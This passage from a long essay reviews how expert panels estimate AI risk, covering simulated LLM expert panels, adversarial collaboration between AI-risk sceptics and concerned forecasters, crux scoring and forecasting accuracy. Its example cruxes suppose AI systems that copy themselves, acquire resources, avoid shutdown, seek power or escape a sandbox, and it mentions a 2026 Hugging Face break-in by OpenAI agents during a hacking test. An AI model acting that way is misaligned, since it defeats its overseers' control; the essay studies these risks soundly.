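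- **Missing evidence.** They removed the names of the agents and the test. The estimates became much worse, and on two of the tests they were slightly negatively related to the truth. This suggests that the panel had been using the information.
- **Human experts.** They repeated the SaferAI pilot. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the human Group A by an average of 5 points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either group.

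The first check is the most convincing because it has right answers, but it is also easier than the real task. It involves estimating one agent's score from those of similar agents, whereas estimating how a gang would use a better AI than any that exists requires extrapolating beyond the available data. The panels differed most from human experts, and from each other, when they had to look furthest ahead. The third check is weaker evidence than it seems because a panel that agrees with Group A disagrees with Group B, and no one knows which group was right.

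Simulated experts are also far from independent. Before discussion, two personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the gap between personas had shrunk to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and the narrow spread of their final estimates makes them look much more certain than they should. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread or the disagreement between models as a better guide to uncertainty.

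The main advantage of simulated panels is that researchers can rerun them. In the ransomware study, both simulated panels estimated that AI would reduce the average ransom. The briefing said that 30 per cent of victims pay a ransom and that those victims pay $550,000. The panels' written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had started by multiplying the two figures. When Lorenz and Fritz stated more clearly which figure they wanted, the gap largely disappeared. A human panel could give its questions to a simulated panel first and reword any that the simulated panel misreads.

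### Precision that nobody has earned

Critics can object that this care makes guesses look like measurements. A figure of 21.5 per cent from a three-round study of 272 experts sounds much firmer than "some of us are quite worried", but both may rest on the same hunches. Saeri and colleagues give a margin of error for that figure, from 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, which shows how much the average might change with a different draw of similar experts but not how far such experts are from the truth. Recruiting thousands more of them would shrink the margin without making the figure more accurate.

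Breaking a risk into factors can make this worse. If the true value of each of the four factors in the $50 million example could be anywhere from half to double its estimate, the true figure could be anywhere from about $3 million to $800 million, even though $50 million looks just as exact as before.

A group can also complete a rating procedure when the question makes no sense. One of the 24 risks in the Delphi study was harm to AI systems themselves, but the severity scale described only harm to people and institutions. The experts rated it anyway, and their written reasons showed that they had interpreted the question in different ways. Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of their main charts, which they could not have known to do from the numbers alone.

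The best reply to the objection is that numbers make mistakes easier to find. Two people can agree that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware attacks when one means a 10 per cent increase and the other a tenfold increase. Murray and colleagues say they publish specific figures so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, but they recommend against basing decisions on the exact figures for now.

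The researchers also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They gave a cybersecurity expert a model with twelve probabilities, three of which they had replaced with false ones and supported with invented reasons. They told him that some values might be false, but not which ones. He objected to all three, and his corrections were closer to the original values. For example, he thought 25 per cent was too low for an estimate that had originally been 90 per cent. This is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, and he knew to look for errors. He could also draw on years of real ransomware attacks, whereas nobody has that kind of experience of an unprecedented failure.

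If a panel decides to put probabilities on such a failure, it can avoid most of the false precision by publishing every member's first and second estimates with their reasons, rounding the pooled figure, and stating how it chose its members and combined their answers. The SaferAI pilot published the individual estimates in this way, so outsiders can see that its two groups' estimates moved apart on the fourth puzzle.

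## The case for opponents working together on their dispute

Publishing everyone's estimates shows how far apart the members of a panel are, but not what would bring them closer. In adversarial collaboration, opponents try to find that out together by looking for what forecasters call cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute. Scientists developed adversarial collaboration for arguments they could settle by experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, ran a tournament in 2022 and an adversarial collaboration in 2023 in which people argued about whether AI will destroy humanity. Hardly anyone persuaded anyone else, and that result can be read in two quite different ways.

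### The argument and the rules

Researchers with rival theories usually run separate studies, each with their own definitions and methods. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) argues that the results often can't be combined, and that some disputes persist only because two people use the same word for different things. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought that opponents who designed studies together would bring research closer to the ideal of "science as a cumulative social product". Barbara Mellers worked on an early collaboration of this kind, about why people sometimes judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Philip Tetlock helped run both of the trials on AI.

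Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe the usual rules, which a neutral umpire often enforces. In outline, there are three:

1. Each side describes the other's view fairly enough that the other side accepts the description.
2. The two sides agree on questions or tests that bear on the dispute.
3. Before anyone knows the results, each side records how each possible result would change its view.

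Suppose a woman and a man on a company's panel disagree about how likely a new model is to help an amateur criminal a lot. She thinks the chance is 30 per cent, and he thinks it is 2 per cent. They agree to give the model to twenty people with no hacking experience and count how many can break into a practice network. Before the test, she writes down that she would drop to 10 per cent if fewer than five succeed, and he writes down that he would rise to 15 per cent if five or more do. If they had written nothing down and six people had succeeded, he could have said that he had expected about that many.

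Both members believe what they are saying, so Nemeth's objection to role-play doesn't apply. Neither has to concede during the discussion, because the test result is what persuades them.

#### How it has gone in science

Isch and colleagues contacted researchers from 18 adversarial collaborations, and 29 people from 13 of them replied. About 34 per cent reported that views had changed, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the result was better. These responses are probably too favourable, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished their project.

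A typical example is *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025), which studied how political ideology relates to how far people revise their beliefs when they see evidence. The rival hypotheses were that the right is more rigid, that both extremes are, and that there is no difference. The opponents committed to their plans in advance and tested all three hypotheses in two studies with 6,181 people in the United States. The paper's subtitle ends "The Answer Depends on the Question". Isch and colleagues found this kind of result most common, in which neither side wins but both understand the problem better.

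People who disagree about whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100 can't settle the question with an experiment. The best they can do is look for earlier events that would change their forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament held from June to October 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The organisers gave them incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. Nobody could pay them for accurate forecasts about 2100, so an incentive for accuracy is fully effective only on questions with early answers.

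*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the peer-reviewed results. Participants in the multi-stage tournament explained their probabilities and shared their best arguments over four months of discussion. Neither side materially changed the other's forecasts. The median AI expert finished with a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38 per cent. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 12 and 2.13 per cent. Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about every cause of extinction, but the gap was widest for AI.

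Superforecasters and experts were much closer in their forecasts for the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. When 38 short-range questions were later scored, the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

Karger and colleagues say the lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants were methodically weighing clues about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when an embarrassing result was unlikely. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were about the long range.

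The second finding is better evidence because it shows people misjudging something the organisers could check. The first would also fit a person who sincerely thinks the danger will arrive late.

#### Complaints about the discussion

Several participants and readers thought that the tournament had not given persuasion a fair chance. Rosenberg and colleagues collected their complaints:

- One participant wrote that teams became less active as the months went on, with fewer comments and chat messages.
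- Another noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had been unprepared to explain why he thought AI was underhyped, because he had forgotten that smart people disagreed.
- The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too short to absorb them.

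Other participants complained that teammates gave low-effort answers and that rewording the same scepticism for each question was tedious. If these complaints explain the result, a smaller group with more time and better arguments should have come closer to agreement.

### The 2023 collaboration

Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023. They chose 11 "sceptics" who had put the chance of AI extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament and had explained themselves well. Nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. They also chose 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Most of these were recommended by Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

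Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The project lasted eight weeks. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with outside experts. All participants argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views and identify cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls.

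Together they produced roughly 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions, and people spent about ten minutes on each. Four questions had a longer version that took about an hour.

#### What moved

The median concerned forecast fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the median sceptical one rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six attributed the change to the public and political reaction to AI risk that spring, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, rather than to anything a sceptic had said. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, and one doubled a forecast only because most other people's were higher.

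Nobody ran a comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without talking to opponents. The news could have caused the whole five-point fall, so the fall is weak evidence that adversarial collaboration changes minds.

### How to work out what a crux is worth

A good crux has to be reasonably likely to happen, and has to make a difference if it does. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two in a figure called the value of information. For each crux, a forecaster gives three numbers:

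- P(U), the chance of the catastrophe as things stand
- P(C), the chance that the crux event happens
- P(U|C), the chance of the catastrophe if the crux event happens

If the crux event (C) does not happen, the chance of the catastrophe (U) is P(U|not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)) / (1 − P(C)).

In an invented example, the crux is whether independent testers will find by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A concerned forecaster whose current forecast is 20 per cent gives this a 50 per cent chance and would move to 26 per cent if it happened. The formula gives 14 per cent if it didn't ((20 − 0.5 × 26) / 0.5). A sceptic whose current forecast is 0.12 per cent gives the crux a 10 per cent chance and would move to 0.66 per cent if it happened, which implies 0.06 per cent if it didn't.

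The simplest measure of how much a crux matters is how far each person should expect their forecast to move. The concerned forecaster moves 6 points whatever happens. The sceptic moves 0.54 points one time in ten and 0.06 points the other nine, an average of 0.11. By this measure the crux hardly matters to the sceptic, although it could make their estimate of the catastrophe's probability more than five times as high.

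Rosenberg and colleagues therefore use logarithms, which give more weight to changes in small probabilities. When a forecast moves from p to q, the information gained is

D = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The value of the crux is the average of D over the two outcomes, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each is:

value = P(C) × D(if it happens) + (1 − P(C)) × D(if it doesn't).

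The value of a crux can be expressed as a percentage of the value of a perfect crystal ball that would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. In the example, the figure is 2.3 per cent for the concerned forecaster and 8.1 per cent for the sceptic. So the sceptic has more to learn from the crux, relative to their uncertainty.

These scores would be respectable by the standards of the real project, where the median participant's own best crux was worth 5.3 per cent as much as a crystal ball in the concerned group and 9.5 per cent as much among the sceptics. Six questions were worth nothing to the median member of either group, including whether the US economy would grow by 4 per cent a year to 2030 and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release.

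#### Learning without agreeing

A crux that both sides learn from can still leave them further apart:

| | Concerned | Sceptical | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 to 1 |
| Testers find the abilities | 26% | 0.66% | 25.3 | 39 to 1 |
| Testers don't find them | 14% | 0.06% | 13.9 | 233 to 1 |

If the testers find the abilities, both people become more worried, and the gap between their forecasts grows by more than five points. The ratio between the forecasts shrinks, so whether the two people have come closer depends on how one measures it.

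To predict the gap before the crux is resolved, the researchers need a single probability for it, but the two people disagree about that too. The researchers use the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives a probability of 25 per cent. The expected gap is then 0.25 × 25.3 + 0.75 × 13.9, or 16.8 points, about three points less than the current gap.

All of that narrowing comes from the disagreement about how likely the crux is. People whose forecasts are consistent can't expect to change them in a particular direction, because if they did, they should change them now. When asked about the next seven years, one sceptic in the project thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance of changing their forecast, almost certainly upwards, then realised that the forecast must be too low and raised it tenfold. Since each person's average future forecast equals their present one, two people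 who agreed on the probability of a crux would expect the gap between their forecasts to stay the same on average or grow.

This also explains why sceptics are so hard to persuade. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.1 per cent would contradict themselves by also thinking there is more than a 10 per cent chance that they will ever raise it above 1 per cent.

#### The best and worst cruxes in the project

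The invented crux resembles the project's best one, which asked whether METR, or a similar group, would find the same three abilities by the end of 2030. It was the most promising question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. For a middling pair, known by the aliases Blake and Yael, the forecasts were:

| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
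|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| METR doesn't find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Learning by 2030 whether METR has found these abilities should close about 5 per cent of the gap on average, or roughly one percentage point. Most of that would come from concerned people becoming less worried if nobody has found anything by then. Sceptics would become much more worried if METR did find the abilities, but their median forecast for that was 1 per cent.

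Another question was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. The answer would probably push the sides apart. Riley, the concerned participant, would go from 30 per cent to 15 if they did and to 33.8 if they didn't. Claire, the sceptic, would keep the same estimate either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, so the gap between Riley and Claire should grow from 30 points to about 33.

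People can also agree that an event matters but draw opposite conclusions from it. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year by 2070. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely and four saw no effect. Members of the concerned group disagreed with each other. Vincent, who put the chance of catastrophe at about 30 per cent, would have raised it to 60 because AI that powerful would be dangerous. Stella would have lowered her estimate from about 10 per cent to 1, because the question counted only growth from AI under human control, so such growth would show that people can control it. A chair should therefore ask whether an answer would change each person's estimate, and in which direction.

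#### Can people predict their own minds?

The third rule, recording in advance what each answer would change, assumes that people know how they would react, but there is some evidence that they don't. One question asked what participants would think if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said they would go up to 37 per cent. On a version they considered for about an hour, the answer was 17 per cent, lower than their starting point.

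Concerned participants also tended to predict that particular government policies wouldn't change their forecasts much. But several then lowered their forecasts that same spring because governments had started taking notice.

Opponents can also disagree about whether an event fits a question's wording. Another crux was whether a developer would try to disable an expensive AI system after it showed "power-seeking behaviour", which included hacking on its own initiative. A concerned person could say that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face qualifies, while a sceptic could reply that OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a hacking test the company had built. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that people who expect danger will imagine alarming ways for a question to come true, while people who don't will imagine it coming true on a technicality.

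### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues used the project to examine four possible reasons why the two groups disagree.

The researchers see moderate evidence against the explanation that the two sides disagreed because they hadn't listened to each other. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, and afterwards each side could list the other's main arguments well. But the researchers didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them, so they never fully checked the first rule of adversarial collaboration. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' list left out the first argument on the concerned side's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

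Concerned participants and sceptics expected different things by 2030, but this explains little of the gap between them, since even the best shared crux should close only about 5 per cent of it. They also differed in what they wanted to know. Concerned participants cared most about progress in aligning AI with human intentions, while sceptics cared about lethal technology and real demonstrations of AI seeking power.

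**They expected different things in the long run.** The groups turned out to agree on more than their headline forecasts suggested. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They also gave similar chances that AI would, at some point in the next thousand years, cause extinction, halve the population or make life miserable for most people. They disagreed about when:

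| Period | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The rows don't add up exactly because each median can come from a different person. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

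The thousand-year agreement is weaker than it looks, because the list of outcomes is broad. Two people can both say 35 per cent when one is thinking of extinction and the other of a surveillance state. The median probabilities that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100 were 12 per cent and 0.02 per cent.

**The two groups had different worldviews.** Sceptics tended to think that the world changes slowly and that long chains of reasoning about the future usually fail. Concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, and put more trust in theoretical arguments. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that humans will survive alongside something much smarter than they are.

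The groups also trusted different people. The sceptics would learn most from whether superforecasters became more worried, and the concerned group from whether alignment researchers became less worried. The median sceptic would learn nothing from the answer to the second question.

### Did the discussion fail?

On one reading, the collaboration failed. Participants spent eight weeks and up to a hundred hours each on the dispute, with moderators and a procedure designed to help, and ended up about where they began. Of the six concerned participants who changed their views, three were responding to the news. Karger and colleagues' account of the tournament, that people looked for confirmation because no result would embarrass them, would fit here too.

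The discussion can also be read as a success, because it helped show what the dispute was about. Before the project, a reasonable person could have blamed the dispute on ignorance of the arguments or on different expectations about the next few years. Both now look unlikely as the main cause, and disagreements about dates and worldviews look more likely. Even a perfectly rational sceptic might not have changed their mind, because hearing an argument again isn't new evidence.

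The evidence for the more flattering interpretation is uneven. The finding about dates rests on participants' forecasts for each period, and the gap between 2045 and 2450 is too large for wording to explain. The finding about worldviews rests mostly on how the researchers interpreted comments and surveys, and partly on the failure of other explanations. Several readers of the online summary questioned it. One pointed out that people concerned about AI might trust long theoretical arguments only on that subject, so the difference could be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, since the historical record favors the other side.

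Researchers could test the worldview explanation by giving the same 22 people a dispute unrelated to AI. If the groups split the same way over theory and precedent, that explanation would be much stronger. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest something similar, and note that most of their questions will have answers by 2030.

Whether the forecasts converged is also too narrow a test of the project. Many sceptics thought their own low forecasts were worryingly high, and one argued that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance that AI kills most of humanity. A panel choosing safeguards might find that its members agree on what to do and can leave the probability unsettled. None of the project's 33 short questions was designed to test for such agreement.

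### Questions that depend on other questions

The 2023 project asked participants about each crux separately. But AI is more likely to write better AI in a world where METR finds dangerous abilities, and the project did not ask participants what they would think if both happened.

In its work on conditional trees, the institute uses AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of questions in which each answer leads to another question, aiming for the tree that would be most informative about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues also drew on this work for possible cruxes.

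Suppose the concerned forecaster from the earlier example goes from 20 to 26 per cent because testers have found the three abilities. The next question on that branch of the tree might be whether the developer withdraws the system within a month. If the forecaster thinks this is as likely as not, and would go to 16 per cent if it happened and 36 if it didn't, the average is still 26. But the developer's response would move the forecast by 10 points either way, so it matters more to this person than the discovery, which moved it by only 6.

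Failure paths have the same structure, because each step depends on the one before. The drawback is that a tree with ten yes-or-no questions in a row on every branch has 1,024 endings, so the experts have to choose a few questions at each point and ignore the rest. They also have to forecast their reactions several events ahead, and the participants in the 2023 project had trouble forecasting even one step ahead.

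### Help from AI in designing the tests

Participants in the survey by Isch and colleagues described long discussions of method and great difficulty reaching agreement. AI may be able to help. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in a dispute between psychologists about how strongly members of a minority stand out to observers. They start from the premise that many scientific disputes stay unresolved for lack of rigorous tests, which opponents could design together.

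On AI risk, the most obvious job for such a system is to draft cruxes. In the 2023 project, both groups thought it important whether AI systems with different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and self-preservation. But a question about whether researchers would publish four demonstrations of this had no informational value for the median member of either group. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another said the answer depended entirely on who judged them. Related questions about METR's tests and about shutting down power-seeking systems were much more informative. An AI could write fifty versions of a question in a few minutes, and the two sides could reject those whose answers they would later dispute.

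The opponents should probably choose among the versions themselves, because most models in the TASTE study did poorly at picking the safety proposals that experts preferred, and because each side has to accept the result of the test.

The psychologists had a large advantage because they could run the experiments they designed. A panel can't do that for disputes about 2100, but it can for many disagreements within a threat model. Two panel members who can't agree on the chance of a catastrophe may still agree on how to test whether twenty amateurs with a new AI model can break into a practice network.

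## How to tell whether an analysis improved when the event has never happened

The test with twenty amateurs would produce a number that both panel members could read. A threat model of a harm nobody has seen has no such result, so researchers who report that a rule improves analysis have to measure something else. In most studies of devil's advocacy, judges scored written plans. Nemeth counted solutions, Dhami compared analysts' probabilities with the answer from Bayes' rule, and the students in the pre-mortem experiments rated their own confidence. An enthusiast and a sceptic can therefore look at the same pre-mortem, which produced a long list of risks but left the plan unchanged, and disagree about whether the analysis improved.

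### Judges' ratings

A judge who reads a threat model can check whether each step leads to the next, whether the panel has dealt with the obvious objections, and whether the cited evidence exists, but not whether the harm would happen that way. Experts also disagree about such work, as the safety researchers in the TASTE study did before they talked to each other. Averaging ratings from more judges reduces the random part of this disagreement, but it doesn't remove blind spots that all the judges share.

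Judging works better when there is a known fault to find, like the false probabilities that the SaferAI researchers planted for their reviewer. A researcher comparing discussion rules could also plant faults of reasoning, such as a step in which the attacker uses a password he hasn't stolen yet, and count how many each panel catches. This would measure how well a panel checks an analysis, but only for the kinds of fault the researcher thought to plant.

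### Counting failure paths

The failure paths on a list are easy to count, but the count gives a silly path the same weight as an insightful one. Novelty alone is no better a measure, since a path can be new because everyone overlooked it or because it couldn't happen.

Counting reveals more when two panels work separately on the same system. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for failure paths. If one panel lists n₁ paths, another lists n₂, and m paths are on both lists, the estimated total is

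N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose the first panel lists 20 paths, the second lists 15, and five are on both lists. The second panel has found a quarter of the first panel's paths. If its 15 paths are also a quarter of all paths, the total is 60. Together the panels have found 30, so about half are missing.

The formula assumes that every path is equally easy to find and that the panels think independently. In practice, both panels will find the obvious paths, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so the panel should treat 60 as a minimum. Almost identical lists may mean that the panels found nearly everything or that they read the same reports.

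### Coherence

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. A panel that gives an AI-assisted attack on a hospital a 5 per cent chance within one year and a 3 per cent chance within three years has made a mistake, and anyone can point it out without waiting three years. Fixing such mistakes cut the average error by about a third when the British analysts estimated which tribe a man belonged to.

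However, a coherence check catches only contradictions. A panel that gives a catastrophe a 0.1 per cent chance and no catastrophe a 99.9 per cent chance is coherent, and so is one that gives each a 50 per cent chance. Someone who notices a contradiction can also remove it by changing whichever number is less embarrassing to change, even if that number was the more accurate one.

### Short-range accuracy

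Forecasters often propose scoring people on questions that will soon have answers, and trusting the most accurate people on questions that won't. The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity was partly a test of this idea.

In September 2025, the organisers scored the 38 of its 172 questions that had answers by then. They summarised the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both superforecasters and subject experts had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to the result AI systems actually reached:

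| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results a higher probability than the superforecasters did. One result alone would favour the experts by between two and four to one. That is probably closer to the strength of the combined evidence than the figure of about 65 to one from multiplying the four ratios. Multiplying treats the results as independent, but all four followed from the same rapid improvement in language models.

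Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, where the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The superforecasters expected less change in both fields, which made them less accurate than the experts on AI and more accurate on hydrogen. Overall, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

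Two very simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical individual forecaster. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat extending the trend.

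#### Does short-range skill carry over?

The institute compared people's scores on short-range forecasts with their estimates of the long-range risks and found correlations close to zero. Accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones, so a panel can't use the scores to decide which side to believe.

Nobody yet knows who was right about the long-range questions, so this finding doesn't show that short-range skill is useless for them. The next large batch of answers, in 2030, will show whether people who did well over three years also did well over eight. One of the 2030 questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

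We would learn little about very small probabilities even from a long run of scores. The tournament's median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. If 100 separate worlds each faced that risk, the chance that all of them would survive would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. We can observe only one world, but we would need to see about 100 survive to seriously doubt the 3 per cent figure.

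Forecasting is also harder further ahead. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* argues that factors a forecaster hasn't considered accumulate over time, until one of them decides the outcome. It estimates that good forecasts may reach a few years ahead in geopolitics but much less far in AI.

There is good evidence that forecasting works on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The platforms were generally well calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 20 per cent chance happened about 20 per cent of the time. But the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to rely on calibration where the stakes are highest.

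#### A panel that forecasts AI every month

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. It regularly asks more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public for forecasts about AI and their reasons. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth round, which was the first to repeat a question from the first round, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating questions lets the institute see whether people change their forecasts as evidence comes in, without waiting until 2040.

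*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared LEAP and other forecasts with the events of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most. Experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd was on the LEAP panel and was more optimistic about AI than most of its members. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score had reached 94 per cent by September of that year.

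Researchers also seem to have underestimated how soon AI would solve famous open problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve a problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million-dollar prize each. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, but his results agree with the institute's own scoring. It is harder to say who deserves more trust as a result, because eighteen months of very fast progress will make anyone who expected it look good, whatever their reasons. Forecasters did better on questions beyond the technology itself. As Todd notes, most of them correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

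#### Professionals against AI systems

AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points would occur about 94 per cent of the time. However, four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

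The questions in the forecasting test differ from the ones a company faces in threat modeling, so the results don't show that a company could hand its threat models to these systems. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives two typical examples from the previous season: how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, and whether OpenAI would file papers for a stock market listing by mid-March. A forecaster can start from Tesla's earlier deliveries and will find out within months whether the answer was right. The question writer has also already thought of the event, whereas a threat-model panel has to think of possible events itself, usually without earlier cases to start from.

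A failure path is also a chain of conditional forecasts. A panel has to ask how likely an AI agent is to reach the company's other systems if it gets out of its sandbox, and then what it would do there. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

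A panel choosing safeguards needs to know what a safeguard would cause, which is harder still. Companies with stronger safeguards may have more incidents because they run riskier tests, so a correct conditional forecast could make the safeguards look harmful. Alexander describes how the institute is studying this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what that decision caused. This isn't possible in the real world, but the game may at least show how much worse a forecaster does on causal questions.

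Even forecasters who are excellent in other areas seem weak at predicting AI progress. Alexander says that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

### Forecasting other people's forecasts

Researchers can already score people on questions about 2100 by asking them to predict what others think. The organisers of the 2022 tournament did this and found that the most worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else was.

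Someone who knows that most colleagues disagree with them, and by how much, has probably listened to those colleagues. A score for predicting colleagues' views is therefore a fair test of whether a discussion helped people understand each other, but a poor test of who is right, because a perfect prediction shows only that someone knows what the majority thinks. A discussion rule that moved a whole panel towards a popular mistake could improve its members' scores.

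Questions that ask experts to predict their panel's judgement are also easy to misread. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked its experts what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as closest to reality. The average expert answered 23 per cent for the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23 per cent probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid, would have given the same answer.

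### One number or two

Most of these scores assume that experts should state probabilities. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability is a poor way to describe a risk about which people know very little. Lohn asks readers to estimate the chance of rolling a star on a six-sided die when they have seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank.

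One face certainly has a star, so the evidence for a star is 1/6, or 17 per cent, which Lohn calls the *belief*. The three unseen faces might also have stars, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6, or 67 per cent. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star. The gap between 17 and 67 per cent represents ignorance. It shrinks as people see more faces, and once they have seen all six, belief, plausibility and probability are the same number.

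Lohn also objects to the rule that probabilities must add up to one. Suppose a witness who is reliable 80 per cent of the time accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The accusation gives 80 per cent support to his guilt, but the other 20 per cent does not support his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right man. Lohn's scheme leaves that 20 per cent unassigned.

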